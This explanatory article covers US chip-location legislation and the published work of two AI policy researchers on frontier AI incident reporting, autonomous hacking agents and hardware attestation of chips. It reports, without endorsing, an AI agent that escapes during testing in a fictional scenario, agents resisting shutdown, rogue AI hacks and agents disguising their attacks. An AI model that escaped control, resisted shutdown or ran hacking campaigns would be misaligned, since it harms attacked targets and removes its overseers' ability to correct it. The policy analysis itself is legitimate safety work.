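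The comparison is a bit unfair, since a landmark needs only a signed reply and gets no information about what the chip is computing. But any new code with access to a chip's keys gives hackers something else to attack. The Center's other complaint, that geolocation is brittle and untested at scale, is harder to answer. Fleet Intelligence runs on many chips, but there is no public evidence of how it performs against someone trying to fool it.

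The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. That overstates the June text, under which nothing in the measure may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing, or anything else that hinders a chip's functions. The bill wouldn't oblige Commerce to demand such features, but it doesn't ban them, and it leaves Commerce's other powers as they are. Critics also had some grounds for suspicion in 2025, when the bill still required Commerce to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function. The technical note went further and suggested slowing or deactivating chips that fail a check, once the system had proved reliable.

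The main privacy concern is probably the optional record, not the timing itself. Timing gives a landmark only a chip's rough location, but a complete record would show the US government how much computing power each foreign company has and where. The June text would require Commerce to explain how the rules apply in countries with their own privacy or data-storage laws, and to allow flexibility there. Commerce would also have to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity if it later strengthened the requirements. The text does not limit how long Commerce may keep the record.

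Chow reported that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, warned in July of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. Liu was responding to all three bills, of which the Chip Security Act restricts lawful sales the least.

Sellers worry more about delay. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new BIS licensing rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. He was happy to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it would help get sales approved. The bill's supporters have similarly argued from the start that the government could relax its controls on chips whose location it can verify. Under the June text, Commerce would only make recommendations on this, so exporters would take on the checks with no guarantee of easier sales.

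Others think the bill requires too little. Rehman, a blogger who admits she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler could have time to move the evidence. She also thinks the deadlines are far too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The June text supports her concern about deadlines, since it would give Commerce two years to assess whether the first set of checks needed strengthening and up to two more to require any improvements. A weakness that smugglers found in the first month could therefore stay open for four years.

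## What else have Brass and Aarne published since 2024?

Brass co-wrote two other known papers, one on what AI developers should report to governments and one on AI systems that carry out cyberattacks. There is apparently no public record of which parts he wrote. He does not seem to have published anything else under either form of his name. Aarne has published much more, mostly on how outsiders could verify what chips and data centres are doing.

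### Reporting dangers to governments and rivals

The companies that build the most advanced AI models usually learn about the models' dangers before anyone else does. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for passing that knowledge on. Brass is fourth of the ten authors, but the names after Kolt's are alphabetical, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. Three of the ten, including Kolt, worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to report.

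Under the proposal, only governments would get details of how developers build and use their models, including current and planned training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all get safety test results, reports of accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception or weapons development, and descriptions of the safeguards.

This split is also the main protection for commercial secrets. A report on an accident would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. The line is sometimes hard to draw, because a new technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard but can also make the model more useful, which would interest competitors. Kolt and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition, and give sample lists for cybersecurity and biosecurity instead.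 Under the cybersecurity list, developers would tell governments what hardware they train on and where the data centres are. BIS is among the agencies they suggest as recipients, so it could learn some of the same things from these reports as from a location check, though it would have to trust what the developer reported.

Developers would receive safety information from others only if they contributed their own. This gives companies a reason to join, but it also keeps warnings from developers who stay out, who may need them most.

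Kolt and colleagues describe a voluntary route to reporting and a legal one. Under the voluntary route, reports that might embarrass a company would go to its rivals without its name, but trusted government bodies would still see who sent them. Companies could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they kept reporting in good faith. The legal route would add penalties for false reports, money for government expertise, and "safe harbors" that protect companies from being sued over what they disclose. A company that must hand over its test results has a reason to test less thoroughly, and the safe harbors are meant to address this. They would remove only the legal risk, since a bad result could still hurt the company's reputation.

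### Which proposals are now law?

Several of these ideas have since become legal duties, though not necessarily because of the paper. Kolt and colleagues described a growing consensus among experts that developers should report safety information. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of their main examples, an executive order by President Biden that required reports on the largest models.

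California then went further than the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. These deadlines settle when a developer should report, which Kolt and colleagues had left open. Before releasing a new model, developers must publish a summary of its abilities, its intended uses and the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, they must also send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. New York and Illinois have also passed laws with incident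 reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act has had similar rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and keep technical documentation that the Office can request. Neither California nor the EU makes developers share their findings with one another, so the reciprocity rule, probably the most distinctive part of the 2024 proposal, is still voluntary.

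The California law also did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, as Pho reported in September in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The 2024 proposal would probably have covered the case, since it included reporting of near misses and of systems that break into networks. That same month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His office released its next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

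### When could AI run a hacking campaign by itself?

The March 2026 report *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, which lists Brass last of seven authors under a longer name, is about one of the dangers that developers would have to report under the 2024 proposal. Kraprayoon and colleagues use the term HACCA for an AI system that can run a hacking campaign from start to finish without human supervision. It must at least match ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million to spend. That is the third of five levels on a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and roughly what a serious criminal gang can do. One general chapter covers how such a system might keep itself running and avoid being shut down.

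In March 2026, Kraprayoon and colleagues thought that no existing system met this definition. The closest case they cite is an espionage campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. AI agents did 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets.

Their forecast relies on the "task-time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. They set the threshold for a HACCA at a month of human work, or about 192 hours. They then extrapolated from two sets of measurements, one on software engineering from the evaluator METR and one on cyberattacks from the UK's AI Security Institute, assuming that the horizon would keep doubling at its past rate.

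| | Software engineering | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 6 hours 34 minutes (December 2025) | 1 hour 20 minutes (about mid-2025) |
| Time to double | 7 months | 8 months |
| Doublings needed to reach 192 hours | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Forecast arrival | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |

A HACCA would need both kinds of skill, so the later date matters more. Kraprayoon and colleagues call the result a "suggestive sketch" and give several reasons it could be wrong. The tests leave out some things a real campaign would need, such as staying hidden for months, and the slowest skill to develop would delay the whole system. A month may also be too low a bar. If the work took six months, the range would move to between 2030 and early 2032.

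Reliability makes nearly as much difference. The model that could do 6.5-hour software tasks half the time could do only 55-minute tasks 80% of the time. At the same doubling rate, requiring 80% reliability would push the software date back by about 20 months, to mid-2030. But for attacks that are easy to retry, a 10% success rate might be enough.

There is also good reason to think the forecast is too slow. According to the report, the best systems in June 2024 could do only about 11 minutes of software work. That rose to 6 hours 34 minutes in 18 to 20 months, which is just over five doublings, or one every three and a half to four months. At that rate, software agents would reach a month of work around the middle of 2027, more than a year ahead of the forecast. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but the seven-month doubling time looks cautious in comparison.

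Events since March 2026 also suggest that the danger is arriving early. The report includes a fictional scenario, set in 2029, in which an agent escapes during testing and its makers lose control of it. By September 2026, Pho was already writing about "rogue AI hacks", and LAist described alarm over such incidents as the reason for Newsom's order. A rogue hack doesn't make a system a HACCA, which would have to sustain a campaign for months, but it does mean that some of the harm could come well before a system has all the abilities in the definition.

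The report makes seven recommendations, and governments could adopt any of them without the others:

1. Track how capable these systems are becoming and who has them.
2. Set common rules for reporting cyber incidents that involve autonomous systems.
3. Fund defensive research that the market neglects.
4. Help vulnerable services, such as utilities and healthcare, to protect themselves.
5. Make it harder for attackers to get hold of models, computing power and money.
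6. Set legal limits on how states develop and use HACCAs.
7. Fund research on keeping them under control.

Kraprayoon and colleagues consider the first most important, because governments that misjudge the timing could spend money on the wrong defences. The second closely resembles the 2024 reporting paper, including its protected channels for sensitive details. The fourth includes the kind of organisation Brass helped protect at Cynerio.

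None of the seven is a ban. Kraprayoon and colleagues expect governments to build these systems and want a president or minister to approve the riskiest attacks. They also want states to promise not to use HACCAs against hospitals, power grids or the systems that control nuclear weapons. This is probably more realistic than asking intelligence agencies to give up such a useful tool. The promises would be hard to enforce, though, because the researchers also expect HACCAs to be good at disguising their attacks, and a state that breaks its word might never be identified.

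### Aarne and chips that can prove things

Aarne has worked on compute policy since 2022, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He did his early research at Rethink Priorities and has degrees in computer science and data science from the University of Helsinki. MATS and IAPS's current team page describe him as IAPS's research lead for compute policy, though an undated IAPS profile, *Onni Aarne*, calls him a consultant.

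Much of his work depends on remote attestation, a way for a machine to prove to someone far away what it is and what software it is running. Suppose a bank wants to rent a GPU in a foreign data centre. Before sending any data, it sends the GPU a random number. The GPU signs the number with its secret key, as it would for a location check, but it also signs a digital fingerprint of its firmware. The bank checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the latest firmware. If both checks pass, the bank knows the chip is genuine and its firmware is up to date, and the random number shows that nobody is replaying an old answer. Attestation can't reveal a flaw that the maker has missed.

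*Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS published in January 2024, proposes using this technique to control chips as well as to check them. Aarne is its first author, followed by Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a security module that stops it from working if its firmware is out of date or, where the rules require one, if it lacks a valid "operating license". The licence is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If a chip turned out to be smuggled, they could refuse to renew its licence, and the chip would stop working.

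Aarne, Fist and Withers say this requires no secret monitoring or back doors. That may be true, but a licence that someone else can let expire is still a kill switch of the kind Nvidia campaigned against. Location checks impose much less on a chip's owner, which may be one reason they have got further in Congress.

Many of the parts already exist. iPhones use similar mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, and some video games use them to catch cheats. But commercial versions generally aren't built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The report estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to fix this. In the meantime, chips could at least show permanent signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. To get chip makers to pay for the work, the US government would promise them easier access to export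 markets.

### From smuggling to treaties

Aarne's later work applies the same tools to agreements between countries. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a device that chip makers could add to AI chips to help govern AI internationally. Aarne was second of the four authors, and two of the others worked at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA then commissioned a three-part study of the idea. The last part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes a separate processor beside the AI chip that can produce checkable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. Ordinary attestation covers only what a chip is running now. A claim about future behaviour is much more useful for a treaty, but it is worthless if the owner can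 remove or override the processor.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a short talk that FAR.AI published in May 2025, Aarne (2025) extended the idea from single chips to whole data centres. Processors, GPUs and network chips can already attest to their own condition, but the systems for doing so are a patchwork. Aarne suggested joining them up and adding tamper-evident security cameras and reliable records of who enters the building. An operator could then prove that it was running a certain model with certain safeguards, without revealing the model itself. He thought that customers who wanted security would pay for some of this. The obstacle he stressed most was the lack of precise standards, because a government can't require a feature, or sign a treaty about it, until someone has defined it.

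The largest of these projects is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Aarne is sixth of the 27 authors, who are listed roughly in order of contribution and do not all endorse every claim. The report examines which AI agreements countries could verify. Harack and colleagues assume that verification will be hard, partly because developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres, and because armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover.

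Even so, Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal. Countries could not yet verify limits on what happens inside data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. This would require special checking hardware in each data centre, and another data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results without exposing secrets. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to check. The five-year estimate is more optimistic than it sounds, because the five years start only once governments are willing to spend the money, and the report's pessimistic assumptions do not cover the possibility that they never will be.

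In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), other researchers survey ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements. They cite the location paper, Aarne's study with Petrie, and *Secure, Governable Chips*.

Aarne has recently turned to possible problems inside AI systems themselves. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call on the US government to help protect advanced models from people who would secretly alter their behaviour. Aarne is also setting up an IAPS programme called Institutional Resilience, and MATS lists the risk of extreme concentrations of power among his recent subjects.
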